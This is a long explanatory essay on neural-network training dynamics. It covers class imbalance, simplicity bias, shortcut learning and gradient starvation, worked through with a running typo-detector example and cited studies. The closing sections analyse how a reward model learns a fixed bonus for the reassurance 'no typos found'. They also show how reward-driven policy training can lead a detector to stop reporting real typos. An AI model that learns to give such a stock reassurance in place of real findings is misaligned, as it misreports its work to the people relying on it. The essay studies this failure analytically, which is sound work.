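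Removing the bias terms doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning the constant answer first. Convolutional networks without them still moved towards the constant solution on ordinary digit images. They stopped when Rubruck and colleagues placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that images from different classes had nothing in common. Features shared by all the inputs can therefore have the same effect as a bias term. Book pages share many features, including their layout and most of their common words, so a typo finder without bias terms would probably start with a constant answer too.

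### Why the rare class gets worse at first

On the typo task, the average loss over all pages falls while the loss on the pages that matter, those with typos, rises. At the start, clean pages contribute 0.495 to the slope of the loss with respect to the bias and typo pages contribute −0.005, so training lowers the bias. By the time the model gives every page a 1% probability of containing a typo, the average loss on typo pages has risen from 0.69 to 4.6.

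Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this early deterioration the "minority initial drop". They trained a network on two classes in a ratio of 60 to one. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), recall rose to 100% on the common class and fell to zero on the rare class.

Their analysis treats the two classes as sources of separate gradients, where a gradient is the list of slopes for all the adjustable numbers. A small training step reduces the loss on a given class only if

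1 + C cos α > 0,

where α is the angle between the two gradients and C is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of this class's own. If the two lengths are equal, the condition holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the typo task C starts at about 99 for the typo pages, if each page contributes equally. The angle must then be below about 90.6 degrees, so almost any conflict between the classes makes the model worse on typos. For the bias, the conflict is total, because typo pages push it up and clean pages push it down.

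To test whether gradient length caused the initial drop, Francazi and colleagues rescaled the two gradients to equal length at every step. The drop disappeared, and after about 200 epochs the rescaled version had passed the best performance that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500.

Most training adds a second difficulty by computing each step from a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. About 72% of batches of 32 pages would contain no typo page. When a batch contains one or two, they give a poor estimate of the direction that would help on typos in general. Francazi and colleagues found that equalising the gradient lengths was no longer enough with these batches. The drop disappeared when they also corrected for the noisy direction, or when they put equal numbers from each class in every batch.

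The rare class's disadvantage shrinks later in training. Once the model handles clean pages well, their gradient becomes small and the typo pages have more influence. Francazi and colleagues therefore argue that the ratio of gradients matters more than the ratio of examples. The two ratios are closely related at the start but diverge as training goes on. A harder class could therefore be at the same disadvantage even if it is just as common.

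### Why leaving the majority answer takes so long

Training can take a long time to correct its early neglect of the rare class, and *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It compares the settings a model would reach by training only on the majority with those it would reach by training on all the data. It proves that if the minority's contribution to the loss is small and smooth enough, each solution of one kind lies within 4τ/δ of a solution of the other kind. Here τ bounds the slopes and curvature of the minority's contribution, and δ is the smallest curvature of the majority's loss near its solutions.

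Gradient descent has difficulty separating two solutions this close. At the solution that fits only the majority examples, those examples contribute no gradient, so only the small gradient from the minority examples moves the model.

Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one adjustable number, x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The minority's loss is δ(x − c)²/2, where δ is now a small number representing the imbalance and c is the value of x that minimizes the minority's loss. The sum of the two losses is lowest at x = δc/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.01, this is about 0.0099c, which is close to zero.

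If training starts at x = −2c with a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 525 steps to reach the majority-only solution at zero. The remaining distance is only about half a percent of the total distance, but covering 90% of it takes roughly another 230 steps because the gradient at zero is about 200 times smaller than it was at the start.

Gradient descent slows down near any minimum of this shape, so part of this slowness has nothing to do with minorities. Bachoc and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to leave the majority-only solution. The bound depends on the curvature of the loss and on how much of the gap the model has to close, but not on the size of the imbalance. The evidence that greater imbalance causes a longer delay comes from their experiments.

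Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay on CIFAR-2, an image task in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. They first trained a network on the majority alone, then continued training it on all the data. Over 30 runs, the network took an average of 469 epochs to settle into the nearby full-data solution, even though its weights moved a distance of only 0.6% of their overall size.

This test deliberately uses the worst starting point. In a related comparison on the same task, a network with an ordinary random initialization reached 99% accuracy on the minority after 140 epochs, while one that started at the majority-only solution took 600. The ordinary network reached 99% accuracy overall after about 100 epochs. If a developer had stopped training then, the network's loss on the minority would have been much higher than at epoch 140.

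Bachoc and colleagues define a general measure of this kind of delay, the "catch-up overcost". They choose a target accuracy and record when the model first reaches it overall and when it first reaches it on the minority. The overcost is the extra time the minority takes, divided by the time to reach the target overall. An overcost of 100% means the minority takes twice as long.

They measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after removing between 20% and 99% of the images from one class. The table gives results for three networks and a target of 90%.

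| Network | 1% of the rare class's images kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (543,000 weights) | 450% | 275% | 166% | 0% |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 292% | 164% | 113% | 0% |
| ResNet101 (42 million) | 145% | 90% | 64% | 0% |

Keeping 1% of the rare class leaves 50 of its images among about 45,000 others. In that condition, ResNet18's accuracy on the rare class stayed close to zero for about 60 epochs. The delay grew with the imbalance in every network at this target, and larger networks generally had shorter delays. With a target of 99%, the relative delays were much smaller, partly because a model needs longer to reach 99% overall. ResNet18's relative delay was 61% in the most imbalanced condition.

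The delay depends on more than how rare the minority is. In two other datasets the minority was about 3% of the examples, but the overcost was 45% for bluish satellite images and 416% for high-income women in census records. The typo model is a more extreme case. It reaches 99% accuracy after one step and never catches up, because no page's probability ever rises back above 50%.

### How widely the pattern holds

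In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive recent check, training networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. Accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three epochs on all 30, and accuracy on the rare class fell to zero early in training on most of them. On three balanced datasets, the networks learned both classes at about the same rate.

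The exceptions help explain when the initial drop occurs. One dataset had 110 common examples for every rare one, but the two classes were so different that the network learned both equally fast. Another had a ratio of 111 to one but over 1,290 rare examples, and the network learned the rare class more slowly but without the initial drop. A dataset with a ratio of only 36 to one did show the drop, and it had just seven rare examples.

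Mustapha and colleagues attribute this contrast to the number of rare examples. Batch size may also have contributed, since it was a fixed fraction of each dataset, between a hundredth and a thirty-second. An average batch would contain a dozen or more rare examples if the dataset had 1,290 of them, but most batches would contain none if it had only seven. Francazi and colleagues found that the direction of the rare class's gradient is least reliable when batches contain no rare examples.

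The networks eventually fitted nearly all their training examples, including the rare ones, but on new data they usually did much worse on the rare class than on the common one. Mustapha and colleagues conclude that the networks had largely memorised the rare examples. A typo finder could likewise memorise its 100 typo pages instead of learning what a typo looks like. More training can therefore stop it from giving the constant answer on its training pages without making it useful on new ones.

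### People learning an uneven task

Rubruck and colleagues also gave their hierarchical task to ten people, disguised as a game about planets and plants. Each of eight planets went with three plants, and some plants went with several planets. Participants saw a planet, chose three plants and learned which were right, repeating the trial until they made no mistakes. They played for about an hour a day on three days, and earned a bonus for each plant they chose correctly at the first attempt.

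At first, participants increasingly chose the most widely shared plants for planets where those plants didn't belong. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern. The networks also made this error early in training. Linear networks without bias terms learned the task without making it, so the error isn't an unavoidable stage of learning this task.

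The similarity suggests but doesn't show that people and networks learn by the same mechanism. Deliberate guessing would produce the same result, because someone who cannot yet tell the planets apart will earn more by choosing plants that go with many of them. Rubruck and colleagues compared only the general shape of the learning curves, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether the effect in people comes from something like a built-in bias or from similarities between the stimuli.

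### People searching for rare targets

A larger body of research concerns people who already know what they are looking for. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer can raise the share of them that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, with nothing else about the task changed.

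Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rare targets made people much less willing to report a target, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but did not reliably change their ability to distinguish targets from other items. Similarly, the typo model learns to tell flagged pages from the others but never reports a typo.

The shift was also larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms a correct "nothing there", much as most labels in the typo task mark a page as clean. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start counting more things as targets when targets become rare.

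The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those lacked enough reported data.

Experience does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read in that time showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the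 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

The two conditions differed in more than the share of cancers. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each inserted scan, mixed in with those of real patients, while in the laboratory all six radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since it should have been higher in the clinic. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), consistent with a greater reluctance to report cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

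People can miss most targets of a kind that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* summarises data from an airport-screening game in which players found only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so reluctance to report them may not explain the whole difference.

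Other studies complicate the comparison with networks. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. The people who made these errors had not learned to ignore the target.

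Boredom may be even more important. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of trials for some participants and on 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets. Participants received no feedback, so the result doesn't rule out the shift that Caruso and colleagues found, which was strongest with feedback. But misses caused by mind wandering are not evidence about how networks learn, because gradient descent has no equivalent.

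Feedback on known targets may help people without making them more willing to report one. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted extra trials with known targets and told people how they had done. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the improvement was mainly for targets of the same kind as the inserted ones. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew people's attention towards the features of those targets, while their threshold for reporting one stayed the same.

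## Simple rules before harder ones, and when the harder rule takes over

Once a typo learner has found the optimal constant solution, a 1% probability for every page, it can lower its loss further only by using information about the page. Some rules for this are much easier to learn than others. Suppose one publisher supplied 2,000 of the 10,000 pages and 60 of the 100 pages with typos. Giving that publisher's pages a probability of 3%, and all other pages 0.5%, lowers the loss a little without using the words on the page. Page length also helps, because longer pages have more room for typos.

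A harder rule flags words that aren't in a dictionary. It catches "recieve", but also surnames and foreign words. Suppose the publisher's old detector uses this rule, and the 10 typo pages it misses contain real-word errors, such as "form" for "from". No word list can catch these errors, so finding them takes a rule that depends on grammar and meaning.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn simple rules earlier than complex ones, or instead of them. For example, a typo finder might first learn to flag words that aren't in the dictionary. If networks only learn simple rules earlier, then with enough training it will also learn to catch "form" typed for "from". If they learn simple rules instead of complex ones, it may never learn to catch that error.

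### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers disagree on what makes a rule simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists more than half a dozen definitions. The choice matters because four meanings of "simple" put the typo rules in different orders.

A simple rule can mean one that is close to linear. A linear rule gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared networks with linear classifiers at each stage of training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of data for each update. A linear classifier accounted for most of what the network could do until the network had learned almost the best linear classifier available. The network then learned more complex functions and kept what it had already learned. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah,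 Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses a related definition that counts the straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, so a rule that needs one straight line is simpler than one that needs four.

A function can also be simple in the sense that its output changes gradually as its input changes. Such a function is called low-frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that deep networks learn low-frequency functions faster. For functions of a single input, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that training time grows with the square of the frequency, so a pattern that oscillates ten times as fast takes about 100 times as long to learn. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the same bias in modern image classifiers.

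Another definition of simplicity is based on the data instead of the function. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that networks first use low-order statistics, such as the average input in each class, and only later use more complicated ways inputs vary together. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested this with artificial data that matched the training set only in its low-order statistics. Networks did well on this data early in training and lost that ability later. When the researchers edited images of one class to have the low-order statistics of another, networks early in training classified them as the other class. In text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of words and short sequences of words. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe evidence that a language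 model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples.

Finally, simple can mean short to describe. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Part of the evidence that networks favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity comes from untrained networks with random weights, and training may not preserve that preference. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial random weights in image classifiers. With slow SGD, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the starting scale, even though every network fitted over 99.5% of its training examples. With Adam and Muon, two newer alternatives to SGD, the range was only about four points. A well-tuned version of SGD removed the difference. A preference in untrained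 networks is therefore weak evidence about trained ones, although scale is only one aspect of a network's initialization.

The table applies the four meanings to the typo rules, with doubled words such as "the the" added.

| Rule | Near-linear? | Slowly varying? | Low-order statistics? | Short to describe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on every page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publisher or page length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
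| Word absent from the dictionary | Yes, with one weight per word | No, one letter changes the answer | Yes, single words are enough | No, it needs the word list |
| Doubled word | No | No | Partly, it needs pairs of words | Yes |
| "Form" for "from" | No | No | No, it needs longer sequences | No |

The definitions of simplicity rank the easiest and hardest rules the same way but differ on the ones in between. Paren expects them to agree in most practical cases, because all the definitions on that list reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. Biderman and colleagues are more cautious about two of them, noting that low frequency is a property of the learned function and low order is a property of the data, so neither straightforwardly generalises the other.

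Parity, the kind of rule Paren uses in experiments, is an extreme example of a rule that is short to describe but very hard for a network to learn. The input is 20 bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among a secret set of ten is odd. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten, so it takes fewer than 18 bits to specify the right one. But any nine of those ten bits reveal nothing about the answer, so a network that has learned only part of the rule does no better than guessing.

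### What a harder rule costs and what it saves

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the short-description view into a prediction about when a network will change rules. Imagine sending the labels of N pages to someone who already has the pages. The sender can transmit a rule and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its predictions. A better rule takes more bits to transmit but leaves less to correct. The learner, in this account, chooses the rule p with the lowest total

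L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the excess data cost, meaning the average number of extra bits per page that result from using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. The model cost L(p) is the same however many pages there are, while the data cost grows with every page. A harder rule takes over when

N = (extra model cost of the harder rule) / (bits it saves per page).

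If a perfect typo rule exists, its excess data cost is zero. The constant answer costs

−π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

bits per page, which is 0.081 at a base rate of 1%. This is the constant's log loss of 0.056, converted from natural logarithms to bits. Suppose the perfect rule takes a million more bits to describe than the constant. The next table shows when it pays.

| Base rate | Bits saved per page | Pages needed | Typo pages among them |
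|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 million | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 million | 88,000 |

When typos are rarer, the model needs more pages before it gives up the constant answer, but those pages contain fewer typos in total. The constant answer does worse on each typo page when typos are rare, so each one is a stronger reason to give it up. Almost all of the extra pages are clean, and giving up the constant answer improves the model's results on those very little.

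The running example has only 10,000 pages, and the perfect rule would save about 808 bits in total on them. Any rule that takes more bits than that to describe does worse than the constant.

The perfect rule also has competitors other than the constant. For the figures below, we assume for illustration that the publisher rule needs 1,000 more bits than the constant, and that the dictionary rule needs 200,000 more bits than the constant.

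| Rule | Extra model cost (bits) | Data cost (bits per page) | Cheapest from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on every page | 0 | 0.081 | The start |
| Publisher | 1,000 | 0.075 | 180,000 pages |
| Dictionary | 200,000 | 0.037 | 5.2 million pages |
| Perfect rule | 1,000,000 | 0 | 21.5 million pages |

When the dictionary rule is available, the perfect rule takes over at 21.5 million pages instead of 12 million. A fairly good rule delays a perfect one because it already provides most of the available savings.

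### Testing the account on coloured digits

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate its length from how fast a network learns the rule. They shuffle every feature of the data except one, train networks on larger and larger samples, and add up the excess loss on new examples until learning levels off. The total is their estimate, and it is low for a rule that a network picks up from a few examples.

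The account is partly circular because it measures how easy a rule is to learn without explaining why. But its prediction could still fail, because ease is measured for each rule by itself, while the prediction is about which rule a network will use when several are available.

The test used a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. Small networks had to classify each digit as below 5 or as 5 and higher. In the first setup, the shape of the digit always gave the right label, while the colour, red or green, agreed with the label 75% of the time. By the formula, relying on colour carries a penalty of about 0.81 bits per image, so the total penalty is small for a small sample but grows with the number of images.

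As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. Marty and colleagues measured reliance by shuffling one feature among the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. They also varied how well colour predicted the label, and the networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was a weaker predictor.

Across all configurations, including a second setup with different features, the predicted and observed sample sizes at which the change occurred had a correlation of 0.976. The main difference was that the theory predicts a sudden change, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while. The evidence comes only from networks with two hidden layers on a toy task, because estimating the model cost requires training a new network for every sample size.

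### When more data leads to an unreliable rule

In the second setup, networks could score higher by abandoning the right rule. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, so a network that used the digit's shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Each image also came from one of two equally common sources, which used opposite colour codes, so colour alone was useless. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image showed one of 50 patterns that belonged to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source, decode the colour and predict every label, including the flipped ones.

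The networks relied on shape most at intermediate sample sizes. With more data, they switched to using the edge patterns, a rule that would fail on images from any new source. Giving each source more patterns to memorise delayed the switch.

Something similar could happen to a typo finder. Suppose two proofreaders label the pages, each overlooks different kinds of typo, and the file number reveals who labelled which page. A model that looks for typos will sometimes disagree with both proofreaders. With enough pages, it can predict the labels better by learning which typos each proofreader overlooks and using the file number to identify the proofreader. It then finds fewer of the typos that the proofreaders missed.

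Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes protect the intended rule, because a more complicated and less reliable rule is then too complex to be worth learning. More data helps if the intended rule predicts the labels best, and hurts if some other rule predicts them better. In practice, it is hard to tell which case applies, because accuracy on pages from the same source rises in both.

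The formula also omits the order of the examples and the length of training, both of which can matter. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were taught a simple rule that covered most cases, along with its exceptions. At the final test, 30.2% of those who saw the examples in no special order were still using only the simple rule, compared with 22.2% of those who started with the simple cases and 56.9% of those who started with the complex ones. In the group with no special order, people were much more likely to arrive at the full rule from the simple rule than from any other strategy.

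A large dataset can justify a harder rule, but a network must also train long enough to find it. In Paren's parity experiments, a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, did worse on long parities after Paren raised the number of examples from 8,000 to 240,000, doubled the training steps and widened the network. In the main experiments, accuracy was also low on the training examples when the dataset was large, so the networks had not finished learning.

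### Why a shortcut can persist

If a shortcut predicts every label, a harder rule can't improve the predictions, no matter how much such data the model is trained on. The printer's ornament is such a shortcut because it appears on every page with a typo in the training set and on no clean page.

Gradient descent produces the same result through a different mechanism. As with the pairwise loss, the correction from each page is 1 − σ(z), where z is now the model's score in favour of the correct label. The correction starts at 0.5. If the model learns the ornament first and z reaches 5 on every page, the correction falls to about 0.007. The same corrections update the weight for misspellings, so that weight now learns about 75 times more slowly than at the start, although misspellings predict the labels just as well as before.

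Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two overlapping features of unequal strength in a simplified model of a very wide network trained on log loss.

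In a small experiment in the same paper, a slight change in the data was enough to make a network learn a simpler rule. The network, which had 500 hidden units, had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard techniques against overfitting failed to bring back the curve. A penalty on large output scores, which keeps the corrections from fading, did bring it back.

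Gradient starvation can also help when the dominant feature is the intended one, because it stops the network from learning weaker features that would only lead to overfitting.

The best-known demonstration with images is the MNIST-CIFAR experiment of Shah and colleagues. Each of 50,000 training images had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Their accuracy did not change when Shah and colleagues randomised the photographs in the test images, but it fell to chance when they randomised the digits instead. One of the four networks reached 95.4% with only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports the same reliance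 on digits with all ten classes of digit and photograph.

Shah and colleagues also created artificial data in which a simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were each right every time. Networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%.

Gradient starvation cannot fully explain this result, because the examples that the simple feature got wrong still produced large corrections. The networks seem to have memorised those examples instead of learning the complex rule, since training accuracy was 98% or higher. Description length may explain why. The simple feature left only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty per example, so a dataset could be large enough to teach the complex rule on its own but too small for the rule to save more bits than it takes to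 describe. Shah and colleagues did not test whether a much larger dataset would have changed the outcome.

Networks trained on natural images can also favor simple rules over harder ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studied tasks in which texture matters most and an image's fine detail predicts the label better than its coarse features. Networks still relied on a few coarse features, and used the fine detail only when the coarse features were gone.

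### Recovering the ignored feature

Shah and colleagues found that neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made their networks use the complex features. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) got a network to use them on MNIST-CIFAR by preventing it from learning the same thing twice.

Yunis trains a small network as usual, applies singular value decomposition to its weight matrices, and records each layer's three strongest input directions. Yunis then trains a second network from scratch, removing from each update any part that lies along the recorded directions. After each round, Yunis adds the new network's strongest directions to the list.

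In the first round, swapping the digits in the test images made nearly every answer wrong, but swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 60% of the answers wrong, so the networks had come to depend on them. The networks' accuracy on ordinary test images fell, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than zeros and ones.

The method blocks whatever the network learned first without identifying the intended feature, so on another task it could block the right rule. It also failed on larger image classifiers, where Yunis had more success with a different method that trains several networks to represent images differently. That method brought no improvement in language models.

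Yunis also tried Muon, which developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, but the network trained with it on MNIST-CIFAR didn't use the photographs either. Muon might have been expected to help because it gives all the directions in an update equal strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a linear network trained with a simplified Muon learns all its features at the same speed, instead of the strongest first.

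Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, suggest an explanation. They find that Muon learns features in parallel when each step uses all the data, but that the noise from small batches restores the usual sequential learning. In their experiments with vision and language models, smaller batches also produced simpler internal representations.

Learning all features at once would not reliably prevent shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon, and reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the intended one.

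### Are networks learning what is simple or what is common?

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks have no preference for simplicity as such. Networks may instead learn whatever patterns occur most often, and common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple. The typo task doesn't separate these two explanations, because "no typos found" is the simplest answer and also the most common. Likewise, real-word errors are harder to detect than misspellings and, in this example, nine times rarer.

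There is good evidence that frequency matters. Tachet des Combes and colleagues calculate that, other things being equal, the time a network needs to learn a class is inversely proportional to how common the class is. If 1% of pages had typos, the network would take 99 times as long to learn them as to learn the clean ones. The calculation assumes that all the examples in a class are identical, so the exact ratio will not carry over to real pages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a similar dependence in language models, which go through a long plateau while learning facts. The plateau's shape depends on how often people, places and other entities appear in the training text. Fridovich-Keil's results also fit the objection, since image classifiers' bias towards slowly varying functions was sensitive to the coarse patterns that dominate natural images.

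But frequency cannot be the whole explanation. Every image in MNIST-CIFAR contains both a digit and a photograph, so the two features are equally common, yet the networks ignore the photographs. A defender of the frequency view could reply that zeros look more alike than cars do, so individual pixel patterns recur more often in the digits.

That reply doesn't work for Shah and colleagues' artificial data, which has no pictures in it. In one version, each example has two informative numbers, either of which is enough to determine the label. The simple number is positive for one class and negative for the other. The complex number falls in the middle for one class and on either side for the other. Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost entirely on the simple number.

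The two numbers differ in how consistently the examples push their weights in one direction. Raising the weight on the simple number improves the prediction for every example. Raising the weight on the complex number improves predictions for examples on one side and worsens them for examples on the other, so the corrections largely cancel. A pattern produces more corrections if it is common, and those corrections agree if it is simple.

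The same distinction applies to words. "Recieve" is always a typo, so every page that contains it raises its weight, whereas "form" is usually correct, and pages that use it properly lower its weight. Even if the two typos were equally common, the model would need to learn about the words around "form" before it could help. Frequency therefore better explains why the model learns the constant answer first, while consistency better explains why it learns misspellings before real-word errors. A training set with equal numbers of clean pages, misspellings and real-word errors would test this directly.

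### How pretraining changes which rules are simple

Most of these experiments started with untrained networks, but a developer building a typo finder today would start with a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Such a model has learned to spell, and it assigns a low probability to "form" where "from" belongs. It may therefore need only a small adjustment to learn the real-word rule.

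Marty and colleagues' account is compatible with this, because the model cost L(p) depends on what the learner already knows. They suggest that pretraining supplies part of a complex rule in advance, so the rule becomes worthwhile with less data. If pretraining reduced L(p) for the perfect typo rule from a million bits to 10,000, the crossover at a 1% base rate would fall from 12 million pages to about 124,000. If it reduced L(p) below 808 bits, the original 10,000 pages would be enough. Marty and colleagues did not test pretrained models, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

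Pretraining can make shortcuts easier to learn, as well as the intended rule. A language model can probably recognise a publisher's house style, or tell a professionally edited page from a rough draft, and either would help it guess whether a page has typos without finding any. The point at which the intended rule takes over depends on how much harder it is to learn than the shortcut. If pretraining makes both easier by the same amount, that point stays where it was.

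Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained to match images with captions. They measured how strongly its outputs respond to coarse and fine detail in an image, and counted a greater response to coarse detail as a stronger simplicity bias. An older measure, based only on how much the output changes overall, missed the differences that theirs detected. Small changes inside the network could strengthen or weaken the bias after pretraining.

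The best level of bias depended on the task. After further training, models with a stronger bias did better on images from unfamiliar sources, while models with a weaker bias did better on images altered to fool them. A strong preference for coarse features could hurt a typo finder even after pretraining, because a single letter can decide the answer.

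## How graders and policies settle on a stock answer

Unlike a classifier, a reward model cannot do well by giving every page the same output, because the pairwise loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers about the same page. If the score ignores the answer, that difference is always zero, the loss stays at 0.693, and the model picks the preferred answer half the time. This happens even if the score perfectly reflects whether the page has a typo.

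### A fixed bonus for "no typos found"

The reward model therefore has to look at the answer, but it can still ignore the page. Take the correctly labelled pairs from earlier, in which "no typos found" competes with a claim that is real on the 100 typo pages and invented on the 9,900 clean ones. Let the reward model add a fixed bonus B to the score of "no typos found" and treat all other answers alike. The preferred answer then leads by B on clean pages and trails by B on typo pages, so the average loss is

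−0.99 log σ(B) − 0.01 log σ(−B).

The slope of this loss is σ(B) − 0.99, so the loss is lowest when σ(B) = 0.99, which gives B = ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6. This bonus ranks 99% of the pairs correctly and has a loss of 0.056, the same as the optimal constant solution for the typo classifier. At B = 0 the slope is −0.49, the same size as the first slope for the classifier's bias, so gradient descent should find the bonus early too.

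Giving the reward model some information about the page does not remove the bonus for the stock reassurance. If the model has the old detector's information but cannot check the claims, "no typos found" wins 198 of the 288 pairs on flagged pages. The best-fitting score difference there is ln(198/90), or about 0.8, in favour of "no typos found". On the other pages it is ln(9,702/10), or about 6.9. The bonus is smaller on flagged pages, but "no typos found" still gets the higher score everywhere.

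A reward model could do much better by checking the claims. Checking "recieve, line 14" only requires reading line 14, while checking "no typos found" requires reading the whole page. In these pairs, checking the claim is enough to rank the two answers. But checking is harder to learn than a fixed bonus, and once the model has learned the bonus, learning to check can lower the loss by at most 0.056.

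The size of the bonus depends on how developers build the pairs. If "no typos found" loses in a fraction λ of them, the best bonus is ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 when λ is 10% and zero when λ is 50%. If both answers claim a typo, one real and one invented, the bonus doesn't affect their ranking.

### Rewarding a policy for correct verdicts

Suppose a policy earns one point for each correct verdict, from a grader that never makes a mistake. Its average reward is its accuracy, which is 0.979 if it copies the old detector and 0.99 if it always answers "no typos found". Training will therefore favour the stock answer, even though every reward is correct.

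The two policies differ only on the 288 flagged pages, where staying silent earns 108 more points in total than reporting a typo. If q is the probability that a policy reports a typo on a flagged page, its average reward is 0.99 − 0.0108q, which is highest at q = 0. Training can therefore make a detector that was finding 90% of the typo pages stop reporting typos.

A strong enough penalty for drifting from the starting model would preserve some of the reports. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

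On flagged pages, the average reward for silence is 0.375 higher than for reporting a typo. If the starting policy reports a typo on 99% of these pages, the best policy reports one on 70% of them when β is 0.1, 5% when β is 0.05, and fewer than one page in a million when β is 0.02.

### Why learning stalls once all the answers agree

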